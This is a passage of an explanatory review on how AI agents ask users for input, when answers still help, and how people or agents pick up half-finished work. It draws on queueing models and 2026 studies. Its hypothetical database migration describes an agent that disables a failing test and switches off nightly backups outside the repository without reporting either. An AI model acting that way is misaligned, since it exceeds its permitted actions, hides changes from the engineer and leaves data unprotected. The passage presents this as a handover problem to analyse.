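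These users were at their desks and willing to help, but the requests still went unanswered. Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to fix this. It plans which tasks can run at the same time, keeps a log of each session and shows every agent as a card on one dashboard. When an agent has a question, its card turns yellow, blinks and displays the question.

Sixteen developers from one company each had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks, once with ParallelPilot and once with their usual kind of tools. They finished an average of 5.69 tasks with ParallelPilot and 4.19 without it, and worked 63% faster. The average peak number of agents they ran at once rose from 2.31 to 3.25. On a seven-point scale, their rating of how well they noticed that an agent had finished or needed them rose from 3.63 to 6.19. Their sense of control rose only from 3.94 to 4.31, and their rating of how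 well their interventions redirected the agent from 3.94 to 4.13. Neither of these last two changes was statistically significant, though a study of 16 people could easily have missed a modest improvement.

The dashboard seems to have solved the problem of noticing, but it is unclear whether people could do much with what they noticed. Long and colleagues tested the whole package, so the planning tool may have contributed as much to the extra tasks as the blinking cards did. Participants did not have to review or merge code, which takes up much of a developer's time in real projects, and none of them left for a meeting. ParallelPilot can make a user at her desk more receptive, but its effect on a user in another room is untested.

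### When requests queue

An invented example shows how the number of agents affects the wait for an answer. Suppose that *N* agents each raise a request every *T* minutes on average, and that each request takes the user *s* minutes to handle. Her load, the fraction of her time that the requests take up, is

load = *N* × *s* / *T*

and a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time that a request waits before she starts on it:

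mean wait = load × *s* / (1 − load)

If a user runs six agents that each send one request an hour, and she spends 8 minutes on each request, her load is 6 × 8 / 60 = 0.8. The mean wait is 0.8 × 8 / 0.2 = 32 minutes. If she needs only 4 minutes per request, the load falls to 0.4 and the mean wait to 0.4 × 4 / 0.6, or about 2.7 minutes. Halving the handling time cuts the wait to a twelfth because her spare time (1 − load) triples from 20% to 60%. She needs that time to catch up when several requests arrive close together.

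Handling time includes the time a user spends remembering the context before answering, which is likely to grow with the number of agents. One developer whom Long and colleagues interviewed could not recall what he or she had told the agent in one window after concentrating on another. If adding a sixth agent makes the user lose track and take a minute longer over every answer, all six agents wait longer.

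The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, that handling times vary widely around their average, and that the user takes requests in order and does nothing else. If every request took exactly 8 minutes, the mean wait would be half as long, 16 minutes. Other departures from these assumptions make waits longer. For example, six agents launched together on similar tasks may all get stuck at about the same time. If each request takes 4 minutes to handle, the last agent waits 20 minutes and the average wait is 10 minutes, compared with under 3 minutes from the formula.

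The least realistic assumption is that agents go on raising requests at the same rate however many are already waiting. An agent that has stopped for an answer asks nothing more. Engineers met the same problem in factories where one mechanic looks after several machines, since a machine that has already broken down can't break down again. Their model applies here if each agent works for an average of 60 minutes after an answer and then stops until the next one:

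| Agents | Minutes per request | Mean wait, simple formula | Mean wait if agents stop | Share of time each agent works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 2.7 min | 1.6 min | 91% |
| 6 | 8 | 32 min | 7.2 min | 80% |
| 10 | 8 | Grows without limit | 21 min | 68% |

Six agents with 8-minute requests now wait about 7 minutes instead of 32. The queue is shorter because agents send no new requests while they are stopped, but they also get no work done. With ten agents, the requests would take up 133% of the user's time, so the simple formula no longer works. In the factory model, she spends 90% of her time on requests and each agent works about two-thirds of the time. Going from six agents to ten adds only about two agents' worth of work and leaves her almost no time for anything else.

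In both models, the user stays at her desk. If she instead goes to a 90-minute meeting, an average of about 4.7 of the six agents will have stopped by the time she returns. Together, the agents will have lost a little over four hours of work, and she will have about 37 minutes of requests to handle, at 8 minutes each. A dashboard can't reduce that loss unless the agents can do useful work while they wait.

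*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a theoretical paper, models several agents that share one person's attention. Each agent can carry on with other parts of its task after asking a question, and can withdraw the question if it finds the answer itself. Withdrawal can lead agents to ask more often and still improve the overall result, so the number of questions is a poor measure of how well agents use a person's attention. The paper recommends that a single system coordinate the questions from all of one person's agents and count the attention each question takes against asking it. The paper acknowledges that its model simplifies availability by treating whether the person is available at one moment as unrelated to whether she is available at the next. Real users are available in stretches, and someone who has just sat down will probably be there for a while.

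### Designing for a user who is busy

In *Calm Agent*, Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026) assume that the user is busy with something more important. An agent's task may run for hours while its user gives it a few seconds at a time, so they argue that interfaces should suit such brief visits. The task should continue whether or not its window is open, routine changes should need only a brief visit, and a returning user should be able to see the current state and what she can do about it without reading through a conversation. They distinguish three reasons for a visit: to set or revise the goal in words, to change something with an existing control such as a pause button, or only to check how things stand.

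The system records each task's goal, constraints, current state, available actions and history. Its prototype, Orvlet, shows each running task as a small label at the edge of the screen, which fades after three seconds without activity. When the agent needs information, its question appears there and stays until the user reads or dismisses it, without taking over the keyboard.

For the duplicate accounts, such a record might show the developer at seven o'clock that the agent has merged the clear cases, that 400 pairs are waiting for him, and that he can keep them separate, merge them or look at them one by one. That would be far more useful than a half-merged database and a long log. This is only a sketch, because *Calm Agent* is a position paper and Jin and colleagues did not test Orvlet on users. Their examples are background music, a pair of clocks, a count of a software project's followers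 and a comparison of share prices, all of which someone could ignore for an afternoon with very little harm.

Jin and colleagues leave open how a user should receive requests from several tasks at once. If the system groups them, it interrupts her less often but may delay an urgent decision. If it gives one task priority, she may overlook the others. This problem doesn't arise in a Level 3 car, which has only one task and sends only urgent takeover requests.

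## What an agent can ask of its user, and when the answer still helps

A software agent can send its user several kinds of message, and most of them ask for much less than a takeover. They differ in what changes hands:

| Message | What changes hands | Who works next | Example from the duplicate accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Nothing | Agent | "2,300 clear duplicates merged, 400 pairs left." |
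| Clarifying question | Information | Agent | "Are customers who share an email address but not a billing address the same person?" |
| Approval request | One decision | Agent, if the user agrees | "May I delete the 2,300 old records?" |
| Takeover request | The task itself | User | "I can't sort out the last 400 pairs. Please take over." |

The developer can read the notice at breakfast. He can answer the clarifying question from bed, because it concerns his customers and he doesn't need to know the state of the database. To judge the approval request, he has to understand one action, including what the old records contain and whether a copy exists. The takeover request requires him to get up, open a laptop and find out what the agent has already done.

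Remote assistance is the closest equivalent in driving to an agent's clarifying question. A person advises the vehicle from a distance, and the vehicle keeps driving itself.

Coding agents mostly seem to ask for information and decisions. In Anthropic's records, Claude Code stopped far more often to offer a choice between approaches, which is a clarifying question, than to ask for approval. It also stopped when it lacked a password or other access. The user can then give the agent information by typing the password into the chat, or take over for one step by logging in herself, so that the agent never sees the password.

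### When people take over a browser

Logging in and paying are the clearest cases of takeover in agents that operate a web browser. Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, asked the user to take over to enter passwords or card details, and OpenAI said the agent took no screenshots while she was in control. The user does one step and gives the browser back. She doesn't need to know how the agent reached the payment page, although she should check the seller and the amount. How long she has depends on the website, since a login page or one-time code may expire within minutes.

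Even a one-step handover fails if nobody completes the step. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested browser agents with simulated users, each played by a language model with an invented biography. One user, an older person, asked for a restaurant reservation and offered to enter the contact details. The agent left the form unsubmitted, and the restaurant never received a reservation.

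In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) measured how often people step in. Twenty people each did 20 tasks on live websites with an agent running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The researchers set ten tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and the participants chose the other ten. The agent highlighted each action before taking it, and the user could let it proceed, pause it or take control at any moment.

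On the set tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person 1.6, so people did about 18% of the steps. On the tasks people chose themselves, the averages were 6.1 and 0.9, so people did about 13%. These averages imply roughly 500 human steps across the 400 tasks, but Guo and colleagues report 1,476, which would put the human share at about 35%. They don't explain the difference, so the lower shares are uncertain.

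Participants stepped in for several reasons. Some corrected a wrong click or freed an agent that was repeating itself. Others discovered a preference only when they saw the agent ignore it, such as a brand of toothpaste they hadn't thought to name. Participants also took over steps the agent handled badly, like captchas and drop-down menus. Some stopped the agent before it made a mistake they couldn't undo.

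Guo and colleagues counted control as handed back if the agent took at least one more action after the person had stepped in. They sorted the participants into four groups:

| Group | How often they stepped in | When | Control handed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | – | – |
| Takeover | Rarely | Late | Seldom |
| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | Sometimes |
| Collaborative | At selected moments | Earlier | Usually |

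People in the takeover group tended to finish the task themselves, but the measure probably understates their willingness to share the work. Someone who takes over to pay at the last step counts as keeping control, even though nothing is left to hand back to the agent.

All the participants were watching the agent, and they usually stepped in because of something they saw. The study therefore can't show how an absent user would respond to a takeover request, but it does suggest that agents could ask at better moments. Guo and colleagues trained models to predict when a person would step in. The best model caught 8 of the 37 interventions in the test data and raised 8 false alarms. Its accuracy was 85%, the same as if it had never predicted an intervention.

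They then built an agent that invited the user to step in only when a related, smaller model predicted that she would. Its average rating was 36.8% higher than the earlier agent's, but the comparison is weak because 12 of the 16 participants who rated the new agent had never used the old one. The models correctly predicted few interventions, so people may have liked the new agent mainly because it interrupted them less.

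### When an answer comes too late

An answer is valuable to the extent that it raises the chance of the agent delivering what the user wanted. That value can fall while the agent works. If the agent learns which of two duplicate records to keep after it has merged half the accounts, the answer can improve only the other half unless the agent can undo its merges. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper limit:

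VOI(*t*) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*))

VOI stands for value of information, and *t* is how far the agent has got. VOI(0) is what the answer would be worth before the agent starts, and *C*(*t*) is the share of the work that is already committed, meaning the agent has done it and it depended on the missing information. For the developer's question about which record to keep, *C* is 0.5 when the agent has merged half the accounts, so the answer is worth at most half its original value. An answer about the layout of the final summary keeps its full value all night, because nothing depends on the layout until the agent writes the summary.

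Gulati and colleagues instead define *C* as the share of the actions *so far* that depend on the missing information. Every action depends on the goal, so by that definition a missing goal would make *C* equal to 1 after the first action, and no later answer could help. Their own results contradict this, and the formula makes more sense if *C* is a share of the whole task.

They tested the idea on 84 tasks, each with one or more pieces of information removed. The missing piece could be the goal (what to deliver), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule or limit) or the context. The tasks came from three existing collections: MCP-Atlas, in which agents use online tools; TheAgentCompany, a simulated office; and SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents repair code.

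The researchers first counted how many actions each agent took on a task with complete instructions. In the main experiment, they left out a piece of information and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number of actions, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format". They also ran each task with the information missing throughout and with complete instructions from the start. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted every task, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only those from MCP-Atlas. Each model tried each condition three times, for a total of 6,048 runs.

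The scores below are the share of cases in which at least one of the three tries succeeded, so they overstate how often a single overnight run would succeed.

| Missing piece | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Complete from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
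| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On MCP-Atlas, an early answer about the goal helped almost as much as complete instructions, but by 70% of the way through a task it no longer helped. These tasks took between 6 and 20 actions, so 10% means after the first or second action. In one task, the user wanted a file for spreadsheet analysis, but without further guidance the models produced JSON. A message asking for CSV fixed this when it came at the start. When it came halfway through, two of the three models had to discard several actions, and by 90% all three had already finished in the wrong format.

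Gulati and colleagues conclude that a missing input keeps its value until about halfway through a task. On MCP-Atlas, agents scored 0.36 when they received the input at the 50% mark and 0.33 when they never received it, a difference of less than one success across 28 combinations of task and model. The evidence from SWE-Bench Pro is stronger, with scores of 0.79 and 0.63 for the same comparison.

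Answers lost their value much more slowly in code repair. A goal supplied at 90% still raised the score from 0.46 to 0.71, about two-thirds of the gain from complete instructions. If the formula holds, at most a third of the work had been committed by then. Answers probably kept their value because agents can rewrite code, whereas the formula assumes that nobody can undo committed work. The experiment's design may also hide some of the effect of timing. Some code repairs took only one action with complete instructions, so all five messages arrived at the same moment. An agent without the missing information may also work longer than an informed one, so a message at "90%" would reach it well before the end.

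Late answers may be useless for some tasks, but there is little evidence that they do harm. Gulati and colleagues claim in their abstract that any answer after the half-way point leaves the agent worse off than no answer, but their figures don't support this. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents scored 0.68 when they received a missing constraint at 90% of the way through, compared with 0.56 when they never received it. Across the three collections and all kinds of missing information, the paper reports 22 scores for answers at 70% or 90%. Twelve are higher than the score with no answer, four are equal and six are lower, most of them by a few hundredths. One of the two larger drops is based on only five combinations of task and model. The other is from 0.33 to 0.25, for missing inputs on MCP-Atlas.

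TheAgentCompany's tasks add little to this comparison because they were too hard. Even with complete instructions, the models succeeded in at most 29% of cases. The tasks do show that more work is wasted when the message comes later. When it came at 10%, the agents had done nothing that a fully informed agent would have skipped, but at 90%, about 22% of their earlier actions were ones it would have skipped. This is an upper estimate, since some of those actions may have helped the agents find their way around.

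The experiment measured progress through the task rather than hours, so a user's absence reduces the value of her answer only if the agent keeps working on the part that depends on it. An agent that stops after its second action and waits eight hours still gets the answer early in the task, when it is most useful, whereas one that keeps working may have finished before the answer arrives.

### Questions before the work or during it

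A user who is about to leave would like the agent to ask all its questions first. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 software projects based on real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent began with an incomplete request and could question a client, played by a language model that knew the full requirements. A second model checked the client's replies before they reached the agent.

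Under the standard procedure, the agent asked as many questions as it wanted, decided when to stop, and then wrote the software without further contact. Li and colleagues compared this with three alternatives, using two of the cheaper models. The table gives the percentage of projects that passed every test:

| What the agent could learn | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the initial request and files | 6% | 5% |
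| Answers to questions at any time, including during coding | 26% | 13% |
| Answers to questions before coding only | 49% | 39% |
| All requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Agents that could ask at any time did worse, even though nothing stopped them from asking everything first. They also explained the client's requirements less accurately afterward. Li and colleagues suggest that, as the agents switched between questions and code, they confused abandoned assumptions with the client's latest answers. Agents that were free to start coding may also have asked fewer questions. Li and colleagues ran this comparison on only two models, and stronger models might integrate late answers better.

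Asking questions before starting work suits a user who is about to leave, and the original Upwork conversations suggest that this is often possible. When clients revealed requirements after the initial request, an average of 69% of those requirements appeared in the first quarter of the time between the first and last messages. But the agents in the experiment stopped asking too soon, and when they started coding they had full details of only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. Even GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models under the standard procedure, completed only 67% of the projects. A developer who answers every question before bed may still find in the morning that the software fails on something the agent never asked about.

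### How often agents ask, and about what

Agents often don't ask. Gulati and colleagues ran 300 further sessions with instructions that warned the agent information might be missing and told it to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Judging by the MCP-Atlas results, these questions came too late to correct a misunderstood goal. But these sessions used tasks from TheAgentCompany, where timing made little measurable difference.

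These models date from 2025. The nine 2026 models in *PersonaCUABench* still differ widely in how often they ask questions. On tasks that required only finding and reporting information, GPT-6 Astra asked at least one question in 23% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, and the other seven in less than 5%. On tasks that changed something, such as sending an email or booking a stay, the rates were 54% for GPT-6 Astra, 49% for Claude Opus 5.5 and less than 3% for Grok 4.6.

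Of the 609 questions the nine models asked, only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. Some of the questions about things the user had already stated were probably useful as approval requests. When a user had asked to review the result first, the agents asked a question in 78% of runs, mostly to confirm. A message such as "Shall I send this offer at the fixed price you wanted?" repeats what the user said, but it gives her a last chance to stop the agent.

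Li and colleagues tested whether more questions would help by requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one before it acted. On the simulated users' requests, the share of requirements it met went from 0.434 to 0.421, a change that could be chance. When the agent received the original, complete instructions for a task that changed something, the share fell from 0.583 to 0.472. Five of those tasks went from success to failure because the simulated user, when asked, invented a new condition, such as a year for which the website had no data, and the agent followed it.

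The simulated users were part of the problem, since 78% of their answers in the main experiment added details that the task didn't contain and 9% contradicted the task. Real people may also invent conditions when an agent asks them something unnecessary, but *PersonaCUABench* can't show how often.

The result looks very different from SWE-Clar's, where questions raised one model's success rate from 6% to 49%. The main reason is probably how much the agent needed to learn. The Upwork requests left out most of what the software had to do. In *PersonaCUABench*, only 17% of the runs that did worse than those with the original instructions lost points solely on things the user never mentioned. In 60% of them, the agent acted on what the user had said and got it wrong, which asking a question can't do much to prevent.

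### Waiting or guessing

An agent that has asked a question can stop until it gets an answer, or it can guess and carry on. It should guess if

chance of error × cost of rework < cost of delay

Suppose the agent asks its question at midnight, the developer will see it at seven, and the agent's guess has a 20% chance of being wrong. If a wrong guess would take 5 hours to fix, the expected rework is 0.2 × 5 = 1 hour, which is less than the 7 hours of delay, so the agent should guess. If it would take 100 hours, the expected rework is 20 hours and the agent should wait. The expected rework equals the delay when a wrong guess would take 7 / 0.2 = 35 hours to fix.

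The rule doesn't always require a good estimate of the chance of error. With 5 hours of rework, the agent should guess even if the guess is certain to be wrong, because 5 hours of rework is less than 7 hours of waiting. With 100 hours of rework, it should wait whenever the chance of error exceeds 7%, and it would have to know its own uncertainty well to tell 5% from 10%.

The costs are harder to estimate than the example suggests:

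- **An hour's delay doesn't always cost an hour.** If nobody needs the merged database before nine, and the rest of the work takes an hour after the developer answers at seven, the night's delay costs nothing. The agent should then wait even if the risk is small. If he loses the morning because he can't open the shop's order system, the delay costs far more than seven hours of the agent's time.

- **An answer doesn't remove all the risk.** In SWE-Clar, the models gave wrong accounts of 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained to them. If waiting cuts the chance of error from 20% to 5%, it saves only 15% of the rework, and the break-even point rises from 35 hours to about 47.

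- **Rework grows if other work depends on the guess.** An agent that guesses at midnight which customer database to use may build seven hours of work on the wrong one. The same guess about the last table in a report risks only that table. This is the commitment *C* from the formula, seen as a cost.

The agent can also reduce the time lost to a wrong guess or to waiting. In the developer's case, suppose that it merges all 400 uncertain pairs and that he would need 5 minutes to separate each pair by hand. Fixing a wrong guess would take him about 33 hours, and the expected rework of 6.7 hours is barely below the 7 hours of delay. If the agent first saves a copy of the original records, he can undo the merge in minutes, and guessing becomes clearly better. The agent could also leave those 400 pairs alone and merge the rest, so that only the uncertain part of the task waits for his answer.

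The rule doesn't work when nobody can repair the mistake. An agent can't take back an email to 2,300 customers, so there is no repair time to put in the formula, and the agent should send an approval request and wait. The rule also depends on someone noticing a wrong guess. If the agent doesn't tell the developer that it guessed, couples who share a mailbox may find each other's orders in their accounts months later. An agent that guesses should send a notice saying what it guessed and how to reverse it. The calculation holds only if the developer replies at seven, so the agent also needs a default in case he doesn't.

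### Answering several requests in one sitting

Batching means holding several questions or approval requests so that the user can answer them together, which saves her the effort of returning to the task for each one. Suppose an agent has six questions, and the user needs 10 minutes to recall the task whenever she returns to it and 2 minutes to give each answer. Six separate visits take her 72 minutes, and one visit takes 22. If she looks after several agents, the time saved also shortens the queue for the others.

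Batching delays the agent's questions. If the six questions come up half an hour apart and the agent holds them until it has the last one, the first waits two and a half hours and the average wait is 75 minutes. If the agent guesses in the meantime, it becomes more committed to its guesses and the answers may become less useful. If it can't go on without the first answer, it will never reach the second question. Batching therefore suits questions the agent can work around.

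Leaving questions for the user's next visit works badly when one answer determines the next question. An agent might ask whether to merge customer records that share an email address and, if so, which billing address to keep. If it asks only the first question overnight, the second has to wait for another visit, and a chain of three questions takes three days if the user checks in once each morning. The agent can shorten the chain by including follow-up questions in advance, such as "Should I merge these pairs? If so, should I keep the newer address or the older one?"

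One round of questions is also likely to miss things. Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, removed details from short programming problems and counted how many of the missing details each model asked about. GPT-5-Coder, which did best, identified 66% of the missing technical details in a single round and had recovered 95% by the end of a conversation. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the simulated user in the conversations could volunteer information the model hadn't asked for. The gap still suggests that good questions often depend on earlier answers.

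The SWE-Clar agents also spread their questions over several messages. Their instructions told them to cover one decision per message, group only closely related questions, and avoid a general questionnaire at the start. The gain from asking before coding therefore came from a conversation. A user who wants the same gain before leaving for the night has to stay for several rounds, although these can be quick because the task is fresh in her mind.

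An agent needs to take more care when batching approval requests than when batching questions. One approval can cover 400 deletions of the same kind if the agent shows a few examples and keeps a copy of what it deletes. If the agent lists a payment or an irreversible deletion among 30 harmless file edits, the user may approve the whole list without noticing the risky item. The agent should ask about such actions separately, even if that means another interruption. It can't batch a login request if the login page will expire before the user reads the request.

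## What it takes to pick up an agent's half-finished work

When an agent asks for a takeover, or simply stops, a person has to continue work she didn't do. First she has to find out what the agent intended, did, tried and left open. How hard this context reconstruction is depends on what the agent leaves behind.

### A migration that stops halfway

An online shop wants to move a million customer accounts to a new database. Five services use the accounts: login, orders, billing, customer support and the newsletter. One evening an engineer asks an agent to copy the accounts and switch the services to the new database one at a time. At 02:40 the agent reaches its spending limit and stops. In the morning the engineer opens the project's repository, the folder that holds the code and the history of every change to it.

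| State of the work | What she can learn from the repository | What she can't |
|---|---|---|
| The copying has reached account 600,000 | How the copy script works, and that it skips accounts unused since 2019 | Whether the 2019 rule is company policy or the agent's guess |
| Login and newsletter use the new database | Which settings the agent changed, and when | Why it chose these two, and whether it had a reason to leave the other three |
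| One test is off. It checks that every customer has one billing address | That the agent disabled it, and that it fails when she runs it | Whether the agent thought the test was out of date or gave up on a real fault |
| The agent tried copying each change automatically, then dropped the idea | Nothing, because the agent deleted the code | That saving an order took 3 seconds instead of 0.2 |
| Nightly backups are off | Nothing, because the setting is in the hosting company's control panel | That the agent switched them off to speed up the copying |

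She can find the agent's results in the repository, but few of its reasons, none of its failed attempts and none of the changes it made elsewhere. She could learn some of the rest by running tests and comparing the two databases. But she would learn that the backups are off only if she thought to check them, and nothing in the code would prompt her to.

Despite her general skill, she could do harm by taking any of the obvious next steps. If she runs the copy script again, it will overwrite the data in the new database and restore the old passwords of 212 customers who have changed theirs since the agent switched the login service. If she switches login back to the old database instead, those customers will be locked out, because only the new database has their new passwords. If she decides to copy each change automatically, every order will slow down until she learns what the agent learned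 at midnight.

Taking over a car at a lane closure is easier than picking up an agent's half-finished work, because the driver can see the cones, the lorry ahead and the gap in the next lane. Driving also rarely leaves anything half-finished, so the driver's general skill is usually enough.

Drivers also have to rebuild their awareness of the traffic, and those Gold and colleagues tested did so poorly even with 7 seconds. The engineer's problem differs from the driver's in more than timescale. Extra seconds help a driver because nearly all the information she lacks is visible through the windscreen, but the engineer can read the repository all morning without learning about the backups.

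Taking over a task is difficult when its present state doesn't show what someone needs to know to continue it. This is common in half-finished software work and unusual on the road, but there are exceptions in both driving and agent work. A car that has been braking down a mountain road may have hot brakes, which the driver can't see when she takes over. A user who takes over from a browser agent at a login page can see almost everything she needs.

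### What a second agent gains from a handover

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted an AI coding agent partway through a task, had a second one finish it, and measured the effort of continuing the work. "Handoff debt" is their name for the extra effort the second agent spends because the first left too little information.

KC and Budathoki took 75 tasks, each rated at 15 minutes to 4 hours of work, from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source projects with tests to check each solution. The first agent, running on Qwen3.6-27B, attempted each task. They stopped it at up to three points: after its first change to the code, after its first test result, and after its first change following a failed test. Only 31 of the 75 runs reached the third point, so there were 181 interruption points in all.

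The second agent always received the original task and the files exactly as the first agent had left them. It also received one of four kinds of handover:

- nothing more
- the first agent's full log of actions and results
- a free-form summary of that log
- a structured note with fixed fields, such as the changed files, the last test result, remaining doubts and the recommended next step

Three models took the role of the second agent: Qwen again, Google's Gemma and Mistral's Devstral. With four handovers each, this made 181 × 4 × 3 = 2,172 runs. KC and Budathoki counted how many steps the second agent took, treating each action and each result as one step, and whether its solution passed the tests. Each cell gives the median number of steps and the share of tasks solved:

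| Handover | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 steps, 46.4% | 49 steps, 42.5% | 175 steps, 34.3% |
| Full log | 41 steps, 52.5% | 21 steps, 49.2% | 73 steps, 49.2% |
| Summary | 53 steps, 51.4% | 33 steps, 44.2% | 123 steps, 43.6% |
| Structured note | 55 steps, 50.8% | 39 steps, 43.6% | 125 steps, 44.8% |

Every kind of handover material reduced the work, cutting the median number of steps by 20% to 59% and the prompt tokens, the units of text a model reads, by 42% to 63%. With files alone, the second agents repeated tests and reviewed code that the first agent had already examined. Qwen took a median of 107 steps as the first agent. If that figure covers whole runs, a second Qwen agent with only the files saved almost no steps by inheriting half the work.

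The gains in tasks solved were smaller and uneven. Devstral improved by 9 to 15 percentage points. Qwen and Gemma improved by 6 to 7 points with the full log, but their gains from summaries and structured notes were small enough to be due to chance.

These solution rates also overstate how well the second agent finished incomplete work. In 61 of the 181 cases, the first agent had already solved the task when KC and Budathoki stopped it, so the second agent only had to leave the solution alone. Of the 84 tasks that Qwen solved with files alone, 54 were already solved when it started. Devstral spoiled 14 of the 61 finished solutions when given only the files, but only one when given a summary.

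Given only the files, the three models completed between 13.6% and 23.6% of the 110 unfinished tasks. With the handover that suited each model best, they completed between 23.6% and 28.2%, which left about three-quarters unsolved. Devstral's total rose from 15 tasks to 27, and Qwen's from 26 to 31.

That is a poor result, but the handover may not have caused most of it. Some of the tasks were probably too hard for these models however they started, and the experiment had no comparison condition in which the first agent carried on. The remaining ten cases, in which the first agent had broken something that used to work, are too few to support a conclusion.

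Handover material helped most after a failed test. There, Qwen succeeded 15 out of 31 times with the full log, up from 11, and Devstral succeeded 12 times, up from 6. The changed code doesn't show which test failed or what the first agent concluded from it. In the migration, the engineer has the same problem with the disabled billing test.

No handover format was best in every task. The second Qwen agent succeeded only with the full log in one task and only with the structured note in another. That note identified the fault, the relevant test and the first agent's doubts about its own repair. In a third task, the agent succeeded with the summary but failed with the structured note, which left it unclear whether the tests had passed. KC and Budathoki also saw agents follow a mistaken explanation in the handover, despite instructions to check the notes against the files.

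The saving in effort is better supported than the gain in solved tasks. KC and Budathoki repeated part of the experiment three times and found similar savings. They then used Gemma and Devstral as first agents too, for 6,120 runs in total, and the full log reduced the median number of steps in all nine pairings. But their step counts leave out the work of writing the notes, and all the runs took place in a closed test environment, where no outside changes, such as a customer changing a password, occurred while the second agent was reading.

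The second agents were mid-sized AI models, with 24 to 31 billion parameters, so the results don't show how a person would cope. The format that works best for a model may also work badly for a person. The full log added about 80,000 characters to what the second agent had to read first. At six characters a word and 240 words a minute, a person would need nearly an hour to read that, and logs are harder to read than ordinary prose. The summaries and structured notes added fewer than 3,000 characters, which a person could read in about two minutes.

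### Agents returning to their own work

The second agents had to continue work they had not started, whereas *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent can pick up its own work after doing something else. Its 200 coding tasks come from 19 Python projects. Each task reached the agent as a series of requests, based on the original problem report and the reviewers' later comments.

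Chang and colleagues had each agent do every task twice, once with the task's requests one after another and once with requests from four other unfinished tasks in the same project mixed in. A typical mixed session had 22 requests and 15 switches between tasks. Every task kept its own folder, so nothing the agent had written was lost or overwritten. The main task's requests were worded the same way in both runs.

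The seven agents included Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, so they were stronger than the models in the handover experiment. On average, they solved 45.7% of the tasks without interruption and 34.2% with it, a drop of 11.5 percentage points. The drops ranged from 6.0 to 15.0 points. The drop was larger when the other tasks involved a different part of the project (14.9 points) than when they involved neighbouring files (8.1 points), although the two groups contained different tasks.

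The agents still had their files but seem to have lost track of what they had been asked to do. In one session, the agent added a later extension but left an earlier requirement unmet. In another, it planned to submit its changes from several tasks together when the request covered only one.

Chang and colleagues then changed what the agent sees when it returns to a task. One version filters out the conversation about unrelated tasks. A fuller version also adds a short record of the current task's goal, limits, progress, remaining work and doubts. They tried both with two models and measured the percentage of tasks solved:

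| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Without interruption | 46.5 | 49.0 |
| With interruption | 31.5 | 43.0 |
| With interruption, history filtered | 42.5 | 46.5 |
| With interruption, history filtered and task record added | 47.0 | 48.5 |

The full version almost closed the gap. Filtering accounted for 11 of DeepSeek's 15.5 points and 3.5 of GLM's 5.5, so clutter seems to have caused most of the drop. But the interrupted runs also had much longer conversations than the uninterrupted ones, and length alone might have caused a similar drop. The size of the drop may not be typical, because Chang and colleagues chose the tasks partly by how agents had performed on them before, and each agent attempted each version only once.

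### How programmers resume their own work

Programmers were returning to half-finished code long before there were agents. Parnin and Rugaber, in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, studied recordings made in 2005 of 85 programmers working in their code editors. They divided the recordings into almost 10,000 sessions, starting a new one after every break of at least 15 minutes. For each session that included editing, they measured the "edit lag", the time from the programmer's return to the first edit.

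Programmers took less than a minute to make their first edit in only 10% of these sessions, and over 30 minutes in about 30%. The recordings also showed where 12 of the programmers looked before editing. In 7.5% of sessions, they made their first change without going anywhere else in the code. Otherwise, they typically visited between 2 and 12 places first, and seven on average.

Programmers resumed work faster when they could return to the same spot. In 17% of sessions, the programmer's first change was in the method (a named block of code) she had edited last, and she made it within a minute in 35% of those cases. When programmers looked elsewhere first, they started editing within a minute 16% of the time.

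If an agent's unfinished work could wait for 30 minutes and its user took as long as these programmers, then in three cases out of ten she wouldn't have made her first change when the time ran out. The estimate is rough. Parnin and Rugaber couldn't tell resuming an old task from starting a new one, so they treat their figures as an upper limit on the time spent resuming. But the programmers were mostly returning to a familiar project and code they had written themselves, which should be easier than continuing work an agent did while its user slept.

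Psychologists have a theory of what makes resuming easier. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, model a goal, meaning an intention to do something, as an ordinary memory that fades unless the person uses it. When someone asks herself what to do next, she gets whichever goal is most active at that moment. Goals she has formed since compete with the one she set aside. In the simple version of the model, a goal's activation is

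activation = ln(*n* / √*T*)

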